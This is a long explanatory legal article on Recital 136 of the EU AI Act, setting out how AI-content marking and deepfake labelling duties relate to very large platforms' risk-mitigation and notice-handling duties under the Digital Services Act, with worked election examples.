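# Recital 136 of the EU AI Act: how deepfake labelling supports platform duties under the Digital Services Act

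## What Recital 136 says and the two laws it connects

Two European Union laws are directly relevant to online deepfakes. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets rules for companies that put AI systems on the market and organisations that use them. The Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, sets rules for online intermediaries, including social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Recital 136 of the AI Act explains how the Act is meant to help put the DSA into effect.

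### The text of the recital

Recital 136 of the AI Act opens by describing some of the Act's duties as "particularly relevant" to the effective implementation of the Digital Services Act. These duties exist so that people and machines can find out, through detection and disclosure, that an AI system generated or manipulated a piece of content.

The recital then focuses on the largest online platforms and search engines (from here on, "very large platforms"). The DSA requires them to identify and mitigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that arise from how a service works or how people use it. The recital concerns the risks that may arise when artificial content spreads, especially actual or foreseeable negative effects on democratic processes, civic discourse and elections, including through disinformation.

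The rest of the recital concerns illegal content. Under Article 16 of the DSA, anyone can notify a hosting service of content they consider illegal, and the service must process the notice. The AI Act's labelling requirement does not change that duty, and a label should not influence the decision on whether the content is illegal. "Label" here most naturally means a notice that people can see or hear, but the same reasoning applies to a machine-readable mark, since the legislature wants the decision to depend solely on the rules that govern the legality of the content.

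On systemic risk, the legislature claims only that the AI Act's duties are relevant to the DSA and make it easier to implement. It does not say that a platform has dealt with a risk by displaying AI labels, or that a platform must look for marks in the files its users upload. The articles of the DSA determine whether either is true.

The first two sentences of Recital 136 also repeat Recital 120, as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 120* page, almost word for word. The only differences are an opening "Furthermore" and a missing article. But the two recitals serve different purposes in the preamble. Recital 120 follows other recitals on how AI systems and models relate to the online services that the DSA regulates. Recital 136 is the last of the group that explains the AI Act's transparency duties, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency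 obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) cite that group, Recitals 132 to 136, as stating the purpose of those duties.

The substantive addition in Recital 136 is its passage on illegal content, which rules out the argument that AI labels should count when a platform's moderators handle a notice. With Recital 120 alone, a platform might have reasoned that they should, because the labels serve the DSA as a whole.

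### What force a recital has

An EU regulation begins with a preamble of numbered paragraphs, called recitals, in which the legislature gives its reasons. The articles that follow contain the binding rules. The European Court of Justice worked out the relationship between recitals and articles in a series of agricultural cases.

The beef case is the European Court of Justice's *Casa Fleischhandels-GmbH v Bundesanstalt für landwirtschaftliche Marktordnung* (1989). Casa, a German meat dealer, had received EU aid for keeping beef in storage. The German authorities wanted some of the money back because Casa had stored part of the meat more than six days after slaughter, the limit set by a 1968 regulation. Several temporary regulations had extended the limit to ten days. The 1976 regulation that governed the disputed contracts had no article extending it, but its German version had a recital stating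 that it was appropriate to adapt the time limit. The Court applied the six-day limit. It held that a recital may help interpret a legal rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule", and noted that no other language version contained the recital.

*Nilsson & Ors* (1998) arose from a Swedish prosecution for inseminating cows with semen from Belgian Blue bulls, a breed that the Swedish authorities believed carried a genetic defect. A directive barred member states from refusing bulls that had passed the prescribed tests in another member state. The Swedish court asked whether a recital about avoiding "any impairment of the pedigree" still allowed Sweden to refuse them. The European Court of Justice answered that a preamble has no binding legal force and that nobody can rely on it to depart from the provisions of the act. The Court repeated this in *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), a case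 about export refunds for cheese, and added that a preamble cannot support a reading clearly contrary to the wording of the articles.

*Casa Fleischhandels* is the closest of these cases to Recital 136, because there too a recital in one regulation concerned a duty in another. On the Court's reasoning, Recital 136 cannot add to what the DSA requires of platforms. A user who thinks a social network wrongly ignored a machine-readable mark would have to show that it breached an article of the DSA.

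The recital can still matter where an article's wording is ambiguous. Article 50 of the AI Act, for example, requires marks to be detectable and the technical solutions behind them to be "interoperable". A court unsure how far those words go could cite Recital 136 in favour of a reading under which platforms, as well as the company that made the AI system, can detect the mark. The Court allows this kind of interpretation as long as it is compatible with the text of Article 50.

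One binding article, Article 2(5) of the AI Act, is similar to the recital's passage on illegal content. Under it, the Act does not affect the DSA's rules on when intermediaries are liable. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the article's current text. The liability rules are in Chapter II of the DSA, but the notice procedure is in Chapter III, so the duty to process notices is binding under the DSA itself.

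### The AI Act: marking and labelling

Article 50 of the AI Act contains four transparency duties. Two require that people be told when they are talking to an AI system, or when an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system is operating on them. Recital 136 is about the other two, which apply to content that an AI system produces and fall on different actors from each other.

A *provider* is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under their own name or trademark. This applies whether or not they charge for the system and wherever they are based. A *deployer* is whoever uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. The European Commission takes "authority" to mean responsibility for deciding whether and how to use the system, which does not require technical control.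 An advertising agency that decides to generate a celebrity's likeness for a commercial is therefore a deployer, but the client that ordered the commercial is not if it had no say in whether and how the agency used AI. A company that builds an image generator and also uses it for its own publicity is both a provider and a deployer.

The *marking* duty in Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output carries a machine-readable mark and can be detected as artificially generated or manipulated. The technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. The duty does not cover systems that only assist with standard editing, systems that leave the user's material substantially unchanged, or systems that the law authorises for use against crime.

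Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. This *labelling* is a notice that a person can see or hear without tools. Article 3(60) defines a *deepfake* as an AI-generated or manipulated image, audio recording or video that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear to be authentic or truthful. A cartoon dragon is not a deepfake, but the system that generated it must still mark the file. Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. A lighter form of disclosure applies to deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works.

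Article 50(5) requires this information to be clear and distinguishable, to meet accessibility requirements, and to reach people at the latest when they first interact with the system or encounter the content. For a deepfake on a social network, this is usually when the post appears on someone's screen, and the deployer may have little control over how it is displayed there. The European Commission therefore advises deployers in long distribution chains to take proportionate steps, such as contract terms with distributors, so that the label is still visible when the audience first sees the content.

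One duty can also apply without the other. The European Commission gives the example of a person who makes deepfakes for a family Christmas card. The provider of the tool must mark the images, but the person has no duty to label them because the use is purely personal.

### The DSA: systemic risk and mitigation

The part of the DSA that matters for Recital 136 applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, or a tenth of the EU's population. Smaller services are exempt, even when the same deepfake circulates on them. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which national regulators work with the Commission, used risk assessments from 23 platforms and two search engines above the threshold in its second yearly report on systemic risks.

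Article 34 obliges very large platforms to identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning and use of their services, including their algorithms. They must do this every year, and again before they introduce a new function that is likely to affect the risks. The article groups the risks under four headings:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
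- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being.

Article 35 then requires the platforms to adopt reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation measures tailored to the risks they have found. They must pay particular attention to how those measures affect fundamental rights such as freedom of expression. One of the possible measures the article lists, in point (k), is making deepfakes recognisable to users. Platforms must report their risk assessments, mitigation measures and independent audit results to the regulators and publish these reports.

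Suppose that a consultancy working for a political campaign uses a voice-cloning tool to make a recording in which a rival candidate seems to withdraw from the race, and posts it on a very large social network two days before the vote. The tool's provider must ensure that the audio carries a machine-readable mark, and the consultancy must label it as artificial. The network must already have assessed how its recommendation system might spread such material before an election, and taken measures against that risk. If the mark survives the upload, the network can use it to spot the recording quickly, which is presumably the kind of help the legislature had in mind. But a consultancy that sets out to deceive voters is unlikely to label its own forgery, so in the cases that worry election authorities most, the network would probably have to rely on the mark or on its own detection methods.

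Recital 136's main example of a systemic risk is harm to elections, but the words "in particular" leave room for others. The European Board for Digital Services reported that AI-generated sexual deepfakes, mostly of women and minors, had spread widely on some very large platforms. Knowing that such an image is artificial may help a platform find copies of it, but does little for the person depicted, who is harmed even when viewers know the image is fake.

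In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, added another link between the two laws. It amends the AI Act to give the Commission the power to supervise AI systems that are built into a very large platform or that themselves qualify as one. According to its Recital 32, the assessment of such a system should start from the platform's risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit under the DSA. This arrangement would cover a social network's own image generator. Recital 136 is wider in one respect, since it concerns artificial content that reaches a platform from any source.

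### Dates of application

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council used the AI Omnibus to add Article 111(4), which gave providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty in Article 50(2). According to Recital 38 of the Omnibus, these providers needed a reasonable period to adapt without disrupting the market. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that the duty applied at once to systems that came onto the market on or after 2 August 2026.

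The extra four months covered only marking. Deployers have had to label deepfakes since 2 August 2026, whatever the age of the tool they use. Until 2 December 2026, an advertising agency could therefore have to label a video made with an older generator while the company behind that generator did not yet have to mark it. But Article 111(4) does not require providers to mark what their systems had already produced, so platforms will continue to receive unmarked files from before the deadline.

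## Where the duties of AI companies, content creators and platforms meet

The AI Act requires providers to mark files and deployers to label deepfakes. Article 35(1)(k) of the DSA uses another term, "prominent markings", for notices that a platform shows to people on its interface. These are closer to the AI Act's labels than to its machine-readable marks.

| | Marking | Labelling | "Prominent markings" |
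|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Article 50(2) AI Act | Article 50(4) AI Act | Article 35(1)(k) DSA |
| Addressee | Provider of the AI system | Deployer of the AI system | Very large platform |
| Content | AI-generated or manipulated audio, images, video and text | AI deepfakes, and some AI text on matters of public interest | Realistic fake images, audio and video, made with any tool |
| Audience | Software | People | People |
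| Force | Duty | Duty | One possible mitigation measure |

### What binds a platform

A platform that only hosts other people's content has no duties under Article 50 for that content. In its guidelines on the article, the European Commission reasons that such a platform is not a deployer, because it has no authority over the use of the AI system that made the content. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels and to help people detect artificial content. But the guidelines are not binding, so a platform that deletes a mark while compressing an uploaded video does not breach Article 50. Labelling a user's video does not make a platform a deployer either; if it did, platforms would have a reason to leave deepfakes unlabelled.

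The DSA binds very large platforms, but it does not oblige them to label every deepfake. Under Article 35, their mitigation measures "may include, where applicable" labelling, changing the design of the service, adapting the recommender system and limiting the display of certain content. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) therefore describe labelling as "not a direct legal obligation". They still consider it a clear expectation, partly because the Commission's election guidelines recommend it and partly because several platforms have signed a disinformation code of conduct that commits them to warn users about manipulative AI content.

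The binding rule is the general duty in Article 35(1) to mitigate the risks that a platform has found. Suppose a video platform concludes that deepfakes threaten an upcoming election. It could stop recommending suspected deepfakes instead of labelling them, provided this works. If it did nothing, it would probably infringe Article 35, but a regulator could not prove an infringement just by pointing to one unlabelled deepfake.

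The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *The EU's high stakes bet on taming deepfakes*, calls Article 35(1)(k) a "transparency-first" approach, in which labelling is the principal remedy for deepfakes that are deceptive but lawful. This fits the DSA's general approach to what Enarsson, in *Countering ‘Lawful but Awful’ Disinformation Online*, describes as harmful yet legal content, which is to assess and mitigate risks while avoiding censorship. Article 35(1) does not rank labels above the other measures it lists, but platforms must consider how their measures affect fundamental rights, and a label usually restricts speech less than removal does.

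The same label can serve both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. A deployer can comply with Article 50(4) on a platform by using the platform's tool for labelling posts, as long as the label is clear and distinguishable. The deployer, such as an advertiser, remains responsible for the label. In its comments on the draft guidelines, *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that labels a platform adds automatically do not relieve deployers of their own duty.

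### Worked cases

A person might use an AI tool to make a realistic video of an election candidate accepting a bribe, then post it on a very large social network. If they do so as a purely personal, non-professional activity, Article 2(10) of the AI Act exempts them from the labelling duty. The European Commission expressly applies this exemption to deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and spread on social media. It does not cover someone who regularly earns money from such posts, or a volunteer who makes the video on behalf of a professional campaign. The provider of the tool must mark the video whether or not the exemption applies.

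The DSA has no equivalent exemption. The network must assess and mitigate the risks from such videos whether amateurs or professionals make them. Article 14 also requires it to apply its own terms, which may oblige users to label realistic AI content. Rijsbosch and colleagues found in August 2026 that X had no such rule, while Instagram, TikTok and YouTube did, although Instagram's did not cover images. They expect the exemption to apply to a large share of social media users, which makes labelling by platforms more important.

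The exemption for personal use also raises a problem with sexual deepfakes. The draft guidelines of May 2026 excluded criminal activities from "purely personal" use. The think tank Interface, in its *Contribution to the European Commission’s consultation on the draft guidelines* (2026), asked the Commission to confirm that this exclusion covered non-consensual sexual deepfakes, even in private chats. The Commission left the exclusion out of the final section on personal use and noted only that the exemption does not affect other EU and national law. A person who makes such an image may therefore be committing a crime, but it is less clear whether they also breach the duty to label it.

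If a campaign consultancy makes and posts the same video of the candidate, it is a deployer and must label it. It cannot rely on the provider's mark, because viewers cannot see it. The duty applies even if the consultancy meant no harm, because the European Commission's test for a deepfake does not depend on intent. A consultancy outside the EU has the same duty if it foresees that people in the EU will see the video, for instance because it posts it on the open internet. Little changes for the network, since the video poses much the same risk whoever made it.

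Suppose the consultancy uses ordinary editing software, without any AI, to turn a real interview into a false confession. The AI Act requires neither a mark nor a label. Article 35(1)(k) of the DSA still applies, because it covers manipulated video regardless of the technology. Rijsbosch and colleagues say this wording could include computer-generated imagery, Photoshop edits and video game footage. The network would have to find the video without a mark, but such cases may be fairly rare. The researchers identified 75 deepfakes in a sample of 500 posts, and 72 of them were probably made with generative AI.

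Much editing software now includes AI functions, and for these the European Commission distinguishes standard edits from substantive changes. Minor colour correction or noise reduction does not require a mark, but replacing a face does. Genuine footage with a false caption falls outside both Article 50 and Article 35(1)(k), since nobody has generated or manipulated the footage. A very large platform would have to deal with it under its general duty to mitigate disinformation.

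The AI Act's labelling rules cover text, while Article 35(1)(k) of the DSA covers only images, audio and video. A website that publishes a political article written by AI, without human review, must disclose that AI wrote it. According to the European Commission, a review counts only if the reviewer examines the article's substance and at least checks its facts. A spelling check is not enough, and the exception for reviewed text no longer applies if an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the article. The provider of the AI system must also mark the text. If the article spreads on a very large social network, the network must consider it as part of the wider risk of disinformation, but the DSA has no specific provision on labelling AI text.

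A platform that offers its own image generator can have duties under both the AI Act and the DSA. As the generator's provider, it must mark the images. If its marketing department uses the generator to make a deepfake for an advertisement, the platform is also a deployer and must label the deepfake. When another company uses the generator for its own advertisement, that company is the deployer. The platform must also include the generator in its DSA risk assessment.

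Recital 118 of the AI Act does not relieve such platforms of the marking duty, because a recital cannot remove a duty that Article 50 imposes. The recital places AI systems embedded in very large platforms under the DSA's risk-management framework and creates a presumption that the platform has met the AI Act's "corresponding obligations", unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. However, the DSA has no obligation that corresponds to marking, as it does not require platforms to put machine-readable signals in the files their tools produce. The presumption more naturally applies to the AI Act's separate rules on systemic risks from general-purpose AI models.

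Recital 119 adds that an AI system may itself be an intermediary service under the DSA, for example when a chatbot searches the web and combines the results in one answer. It is uncertain how far this extends. *Beyond Intermediaries* (Verfassungsblog, April 2026) drew on the investigations into Grok, the AI system integrated into X, to argue that the DSA does not clearly cover generative AI systems as such. On this view, the Commission could act against X but not necessarily against Grok. Three months later, the AI Omnibus gave the Commission a supervisory power that narrows this gap.

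Article 2(5) of the AI Act leaves the platform's liability for illegal images to the DSA. Article 6 of the DSA conditionally protects hosts from liability for information that a user provides. It is debatable whether a user who types a prompt has "provided" the image that the platform's own system generates. If the user has not, the platform could not rely on that protection, even if it had marked the image correctly.

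### When someone reports a labelled deepfake

Suppose, finally, that the consultancy labels its video correctly and the candidate reports it to the network as defamatory. Article 16(6) of the DSA requires hosting services of any size to process such notices and decide on them in a timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective way. The network must therefore assess whether the video is defamatory under the applicable national law, since a correctly labelled video can still be defamatory. The European Commission gives the example of a labelled deepfake that someone reports as possible child sexual abuse material or as an infringement of copyright or a trademark. Laws against such content protect people from harm that a label does not always prevent.

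Moderators should not treat an "AI-generated" label as a sign that content is illegal. If they did, they would remove lawful satire and advertising, and deployers who complied with Article 50 would be worse off than those who ignored it.

A label may still be a relevant fact when a court decides whether content is legal. Some rules, such as those on misleading advertising, make deception part of the offence, and a court applying them might consider whether viewers could see a clear label. This seems compatible with Recital 136, because the court would still be applying the rules that govern the content's legality.

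The legal effect of omitting a required label is less clear. The law firm Covington (2026) reported that, according to the draft guidelines, an unlabelled deepfake could be "illegal content" under the DSA because it did not comply with Article 50. The final guidelines do not repeat this. The DSA's definition of illegal content gives the argument some support, since it covers information that breaches EU or national law either in itself or in relation to an activity.

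Rijsbosch and colleagues cite the legal scholars Feltes and Kumkar for the view that a breach of the labelling duty is unlikely to oblige a platform to remove the content. This seems the better reading, although the point remains open because the Commission does not address it in the final version. Interface, which supported separating labels from legality, noted that the AI Act regulates AI systems and their use, not content as such. A platform also often cannot tell whether the person who made a video was acting professionally, and so whether the labelling duty applied. Where it did apply, adding a label would cure the breach, so removal seems excessive.

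### Must a deepfake show something that exists?

The definition of a deepfake in Article 3(60) of the AI Act covers content that resembles "existing" persons, objects, places, entities or events. An AI video might show an invented election official in an unnamed town admitting to destroying ballots. On a narrow reading, this video is not a deepfake, because the official and the town do not exist and the confession never happened.

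The European Commission reads the word "existing" more broadly, so that content need only resemble someone or something that exists, can plausibly exist or could plausibly have existed. The word "plausibly" was not in the draft, which Covington quoted as covering anything that "can exist or could have existed in reality". Content showing elephants driving cars remains outside the definition because it has no potential to mislead. The Commission argues that the labelling duty is meant to reduce deception, and that invented people and events can deceive viewers too. In *A Teleological Interpretation of the Definition of DeepFakes*, Łabuz (2025) had already proposed a purpose-based reading to address the problems created by the word "existing".

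In *Deepfake labelling under the AI Act*, the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte illustrates the difference between a narrow and a broader reading of "deepfake" with AI images of crowds celebrating a German victory in the 2026 World Cup. The images show no real person or place, so they would probably not be deepfakes on the narrow reading. On the broader reading, their resemblance to real people, places or events may be enough to make them deepfakes.

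The wording of Article 3(60) is the main obstacle to the Commission's view. If "existing" includes everything plausible, it excludes little except fantasy, which would rarely appear authentic anyway. A deployer facing a fine could argue that the ordinary meaning of "existing" did not require a label, and a court could agree. But the narrow reading does not work well for events. A fabricated event never happened, so "events" would cover little more than reconstructions of real ones. The Commission's reading is therefore defensible, although it stretches the text.

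It may not carry over to the DSA, because the Commission issued the guidelines to explain the AI Act. Article 35(1)(k) of the DSA also refers to "existing" persons and events, but its wording is not identical to the AI Act's. In a commentary on a University of Sydney website, Łabuz criticised the EU for describing deepfakes in slightly different words in three places, two of them in the AI Act, and warned of problems of interpretation. For example, the DSA and Recital 134 of the AI Act require content to resemble its subject "appreciably", while Article 3(60) of the AI Act omits that word. Meding and Sorge (2024), in *What constitutes a Deep Fake?*, also saw possible difficulties, but noted that the final AI Act was basically consistent with the DSA and closer to it than earlier drafts had been. The Commission has since reduced the difference further by reading "appreciably" into Article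 3(60).

Rijsbosch and colleagues apply the broad reading to the DSA because the two provisions are worded so similarly and both aim to combat misinformation and manipulation. The guidelines offer some indirect support, since the Commission's comparison of the provisions notes differences in the technologies covered and in who must act, but none in the meaning of "existing". The broad reading therefore probably applies to both.

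Whether the ballot video meets the definition matters less for platforms than for deployers. Under the AI Act, the definition determines whether the video's maker must label it. Under the DSA, a very large platform must address a serious risk to an election even if the video falls outside Article 35(1)(k), because the list of measures does not limit the risks that Article 34 covers.

### Criticism of the overlap

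The broad reading leaves other boundaries unclear. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, argues that what matters is whether AI has materially changed what the content communicates, and that beauty filters, extended backgrounds and AI captions do not fit a simple division between real and fake. Sekwenz was discussing a draft of the labelling code and did not take into account the final guidelines, which now give many examples. For example, replacing the background of an advertisement for aesthetic reasons will probably not create a deepfake, but substantially editing the background of a news photograph may.

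However, examples cannot remove the need for judgement. When Rijsbosch and colleagues turned the guidelines into detailed instructions for coding social media posts, pairs of researchers agreed on the deepfake classification about 84% of the time before discussing their differences. They also found potentially harmful posts that did not meet the definition of a deepfake, such as clearly stylised images of politicians, so a platform that labelled every deepfake correctly would still have other artificial content to assess.

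Sekwenz also questions how the two laws divide responsibility. Article 35(1)(k) mentions an easy-to-use function that lets users "indicate" artificial content. Sekwenz takes this to include viewers' reports of suspected deepfakes, and warns that viewers may be unable to recognise deepfakes or may make false accusations for strategic reasons. The Commission's guidelines focus on tools that deployers use to label their own content. The wording allows both, but a platform should treat a viewer's report only as a reason to check the video. It can give more weight to an uploader's declaration that a video is artificial, because the uploader usually knows how it was made.

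False labels can damage authentic content, so Sekwenz calls for explanations and appeals. Article 50 gives someone who posted a genuine video no procedure for contesting a platform's mistaken label. The DSA partly fills this gap by requiring platforms to give reasons for restricting the visibility of content and to handle complaints about those decisions. According to Sekwenz's data, platforms already report some labels on synthetic media as visibility restrictions. It is less certain that these safeguards apply to a label that leaves the video's reach unchanged, even if it leads viewers to believe wrongly that the video is fake.

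## How a mark is meant to become a label on a platform

Recital 136 presents the AI Act's marking and labelling duties as a help to platforms but does not explain how they help. In practice, that help depends on five steps: an AI system marks its output, the mark survives upload and sharing, the platform detects the mark, the platform shows a label, and the label makes the content less likely to mislead viewers. If one of the first three steps fails, the platform has to recognise the content in some other way.

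*UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) describes a deepfake from Ireland's 2025 presidential election. It showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that the election was off and that she was withdrawing, and it urged her supporters not to vote. The claims were false, and Connolly won. Article 50 of the AI Act did not yet apply at the time. Suppose someone now makes a similar video with a commercial AI generator and posts it on a very large social network a few days before a vote.

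Binding rules cover only parts of the video's path. The rest depends on the voluntary labelling code of June 2026, the European Commission's guidelines on Article 50, its 2024 election guidelines for very large platforms, and the Code of Conduct on Disinformation.

| Step | Binding rule | Non-binding instruments |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system marks the video | Article 50(2) AI Act, for the provider | Labelling code |
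| The mark survives upload and sharing | Article 50(2) AI Act, for the provider only | Labelling code, Article 50 guidelines |
| The platform detects the mark | General duty to mitigate risks, Article 35 DSA | Election guidelines |
| The platform shows a label | General duty to mitigate risks, Article 35 DSA | Election guidelines, Code of Conduct on Disinformation |
| The label makes the video less likely to mislead | None | Election guidelines, which recommend testing labels |

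### The AI system marks the video

Article 50(2) requires the generator's provider to mark the video using a technical solution that is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but it does not specify which one. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine for non-compliance at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

Six independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office drafted the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). They concluded that no single technique currently meets all four requirements for most content that circulates online. Signatories must therefore put at least two layers of marking in images, audio and video.

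One layer is signed metadata, information stored in the file alongside the picture and sound. It must record whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated, and a digital signature lets software check who made the record and whether anyone has changed it. The code does not prescribe a format, but according to IPTC, a standards body for the news media, the only one that meets the criteria is C2PA, an open standard for recording the origin of content.

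The other layer is an imperceptible watermark in the pixels or sound, which is harder to separate from the content than metadata. Signatories may also keep fingerprints, which are compact descriptions of their outputs that they can later compare with a suspect file. Fingerprints cannot replace the two layers. A provider may rely on a single technique in future if it can prove to the authorities that the technique performs at least as well.

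If the forger also has a chatbot write a two-line post to go with the video, that text will probably carry no mark. Free-form text cannot hold metadata, and the code exempts texts shorter than 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from watermarking.

### What signing the code means, and who has signed

The code has carried more legal weight since July 2026. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission concluded on 8 July that the code was adequate for implementing the marking and labelling duties, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day. Signatories can now rely on the code to demonstrate compliance anywhere in the EU. The European Commission says enforcement will focus on whether signatories adhere to the code, and Reed Smith says authorities may treat adherence as a mitigating factor when they set fines.

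Adhering to the code of practice does not conclusively prove compliance, and an authority could still find that a signatory's marks fall short of Article 50(2). Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but must show by other means that they meet them. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* warns that these companies may have to compare their own measures with those in the code and answer more requests for information.

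About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, and the European Commission's list of 18 November contained 266. Organisations can sign Section 1 (marking and detection by providers), Section 2 (labelling by deployers), or both. By November, Section 1 had 103 signatories and Section 2 had 219.

Google (YouTube and Google Search), Meta (Facebook and Instagram) and Microsoft (LinkedIn and Bing) run very large platforms, but they signed the code only as AI providers, under Section 1 and not Section 2. TikTok, X and Snap signed neither section. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral also signed Section 1, but the list does not include Midjourney, Runway or ElevenLabs, which make well-known image, video and voice generators. Article 50(2) still binds those companies if they offer their systems in the EU, but a platform cannot assume that their marks follow the code's design.

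The code also encourages platforms to do different things depending on which section they sign. Section 1 encourages signatories that run a platform to preserve metadata on it. Section 2 encourages them to build the common EU label, or an equivalent, into their upload tools. Google, Meta and Microsoft have signed Section 1 but not Section 2. Neither measure is a commitment, so a platform could sign both sections without promising to do either.

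### The mark survives the upload

The video may change several times before voters see it. The forger might crop it, add captions or film it from a screen, and the network will usually compress it. These changes can easily remove the video's metadata.

Like the Article 50 guidelines, the labelling code only encourages the network to preserve the mark. The provider has the binding duty to make its marking robust, as far as technically feasible. Under the labelling code, signatories must ensure that their marking and detection still work after compression, screenshots, cropping, format changes and filming of a screen. They must also assess how well the marks resist deliberate removal and forgery.

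These requirements apply to all the layers together, so a provider can comply even if platforms routinely strip its metadata, as long as the watermark still works. The watermark is especially important for the election video because the provider cannot control what the network does to the file.

Signatories must also prohibit users from intentionally removing metadata, and must not market tools designed to circumvent marks. But a contractual ban is unlikely to deter someone trying to stop people from voting, and that person could get a removal tool from a company that has not signed.

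The DSA gives the network an indirect reason to keep marks. If it deletes metadata that would have identified the video as a deepfake, then argues that it had no means of recognising it, a regulator could reasonably ask whether the network has taken effective mitigation measures. That would depend on its other measures, since a good watermark detector might make up for the lost metadata.

### The platform detects the mark

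The DSA requires the network to mitigate the systemic risks it has identified, but does not specifically require it to look for marks. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), known as the election guidelines, recommend ways to mitigate these risks before and during elections. They are not binding, but they contain the most explicit link between AI Act marks and platforms' duties. Point 37 advises platforms to draw on the AI Act for their mitigation measures and explains that marking AI content "will enable its detection" by very large platforms.

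In point 38, the Commission limits its recommendations to what is technically feasible and asks platforms to consider the effects on fundamental rights. Point 39 covers platforms that people can use to create deceptive AI content. The Commission recommends that these platforms make such content detectable, for instance with watermarks or metadata, test their generators for election risks before release, and block prompts that break their rules on elections.

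Point 40 applies to platforms that people can use to spread such content, including the network in the example. It recommends that they adapt their moderation and algorithms to detect AI content through watermarks, metadata, fingerprints and other techniques, and cooperate with AI providers to make detection reliable. Its opening recommends that platforms "consider" these measures, which is somewhat weaker than point 39's recommendation to have its measures in place.

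Whether the network can follow this advice depends partly on the detection tools that providers offer. The labelling code requires every signatory to make a detection tool available as a public specification, software or an online service. The tool must be free, although a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if its costs are substantial. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society organisations must always have free access with no volume limit.

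Platforms are not on that list, and the code encourages signatories to protect their tools with measures such as rate limits. A platform that wanted to check every upload might therefore need separate arrangements with providers. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage signatories to make detection available within platforms, but the code does not require it.

Metadata that follows an open standard is relatively easy for a platform to read. Watermarks are harder, because each technique generally needs its own detector. If the platform does not know which generator produced a video, it may have to run many detectors on the same file. IPTC notes that fact-checkers and researchers currently have to upload images by hand to each provider's system.

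Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detection tools interoperable. Under the code, they can adopt a standard that routes queries to the right detector, add a publicly readable "signpost" that shows which detector to use, build a shared tool, or use another solution that works comparably well. For an election before that date, the network may have to arrange access to each watermark detector separately.

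The code requires low error rates but sets no maximum. If a platform's detector wrongly flagged one genuine video in 10,000, it would produce 1,000 false alarms for every 10 million genuine videos it checked. A video without a mark isn't necessarily authentic either, since it may have lost its mark or come from a generator that never added one. Forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI without relying on a mark, could catch some of these videos, but the code treats it as too immature to meet the requirements of Article 50(2).

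### The platform shows a label

The network can tell from the mark that an AI system generated or altered the video, but not whether the video is a deepfake, because a cartoon dragon from the same generator carries the same kind of mark. Point 40(b) of the election guidelines recommends labels for deepfakes, in terms close to Article 35(1)(k) of the DSA. The network must therefore either judge whether the video falsely appears authentic or label everything that carries a mark.

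Labelling everything is easier to automate, but the fake withdrawal would then carry the same notice as a harmless cartoon. More detailed metadata could help the network tell a minor edit from a fabricated speech. The labelling code encourages but does not require providers to record what their systems changed.

A campaign consultancy that made and posted the video would also have to label it. The election guidelines recommend that platforms give users standard, easy-to-use labelling tools. They also recommend that platforms offer advertisers a way to label AI content and require them to use it.

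The labelling code provides deployers with a common EU icon that anyone may use free of charge. One version reads "AI GENERATED", another "AI MODIFIED", and a basic version leaves room for further information. In user tests in several member states, versions with a clear text label were more noticeable and clearer. Deployers who sign the code may use their own icon instead, but its main element must normally be the letters "AI".

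The icon must be visible without a click at the beginning of a video and, where possible, at regular intervals. Repeating it helps people who start watching halfway through or see only a clip. Audio without a screen needs a short spoken disclaimer or another recognisable sound. For evidently artistic or satirical works, the label may appear beside the content or in the opening credits.

The election guidelines also recommend that a labelled post keep its label when other users share it on the same platform. This does not help if someone downloads a labelled video and posts it on another platform. An icon embedded in the picture would normally remain in the copy, but a label that exists only in the first platform's interface would not. The second platform would then have to find the mark itself.

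Even a prominent label gives voters limited information. The labelling code states that the label is meant to disclose that content is artificial, not to show how trustworthy it is. Viewers of the fake withdrawal would learn that AI made the video, but not that the candidate was still in the race. The election guidelines therefore combine labels with other measures, such as fact-checks, official information on how to vote, and limits on how far recommender systems amplify deceptive AI content.

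These measures can also affect legitimate speech. Under point 41, platforms should give particular attention to political expression, parody and satire when dealing with harmful but legal AI content. They should assess the impact on fundamental rights, especially when deciding which kinds of deceptive AI content to remove.

### The draft revision of the election guidelines

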